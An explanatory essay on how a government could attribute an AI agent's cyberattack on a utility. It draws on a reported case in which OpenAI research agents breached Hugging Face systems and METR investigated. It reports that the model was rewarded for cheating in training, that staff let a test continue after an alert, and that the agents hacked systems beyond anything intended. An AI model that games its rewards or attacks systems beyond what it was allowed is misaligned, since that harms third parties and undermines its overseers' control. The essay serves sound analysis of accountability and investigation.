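A trace might show that an agent deployed by a company in the rival state attacked the utility. The government may have ordered the attack, but it is also possible that an employee acted alone, a customer misused the service, someone hijacked the agent, or the agent did something nobody wanted. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's act if the state instructed, directed or controlled that act. The company's address doesn't establish that the state was involved in this way, and neither does the model's name, since people in many countries may use the same model.

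The instructions in an agent's log are better evidence, but they can wrongly implicate the government or wrongly clear it. An order to attack could have come from one employee with no connection to the government. If the log contains no such order, an official may still have given one by phone, or an engineer may have deleted it before handing over the file.

Even when no one ordered an attack, someone may be to blame for letting it happen. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating, and its staff had let a test continue after an alert. Those facts come from training records and staff decisions, which an agent's activity log wouldn't contain. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. So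 it can remain unclear who is responsible even after a company admits that the agents were its own.

Schneier also says the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The technical evidence could have been the same. It was believable that the incident was an accident because OpenAI came forward, gave Hugging Face details and let outsiders read the transcripts. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A government in a crisis would be unlikely to trust a rival state's company so readily.

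It would have good reasons for caution, since the company and its government would choose which records to hand over. METR's work shows how much an outside investigator depends on the company even when relations are friendly. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with METR beforehand, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that none of the unexplained removals was important to its conclusions. It stood by its findings, but acknowledged that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

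The utility's government could use METR's test for missing records. It could pick 100 requests at random from the utility's log, without revealing the choice in advance, and ask the company for its complete log of that night. If only 30 of the requests appeared there, the government would know the company's log was incomplete. If all 100 appeared, it could be fairly confident that it had a full record of what the agent sent to the utility, but not that it had seen every instruction. Records from a cloud company in a neutral country would help, because they would be harder for the rival state to alter.

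Ministers who have to decide by morning won't have time for any of this. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed a week to establish whose agents were involved, even though they were on good terms, and METR published its findings more than six weeks after the attack ended. The ministers can still have the utility block the attacker and put the pumps under manual control. They can also ask the rival government, without accusing it of ordering the attack, to stop the agent and preserve the company's records.
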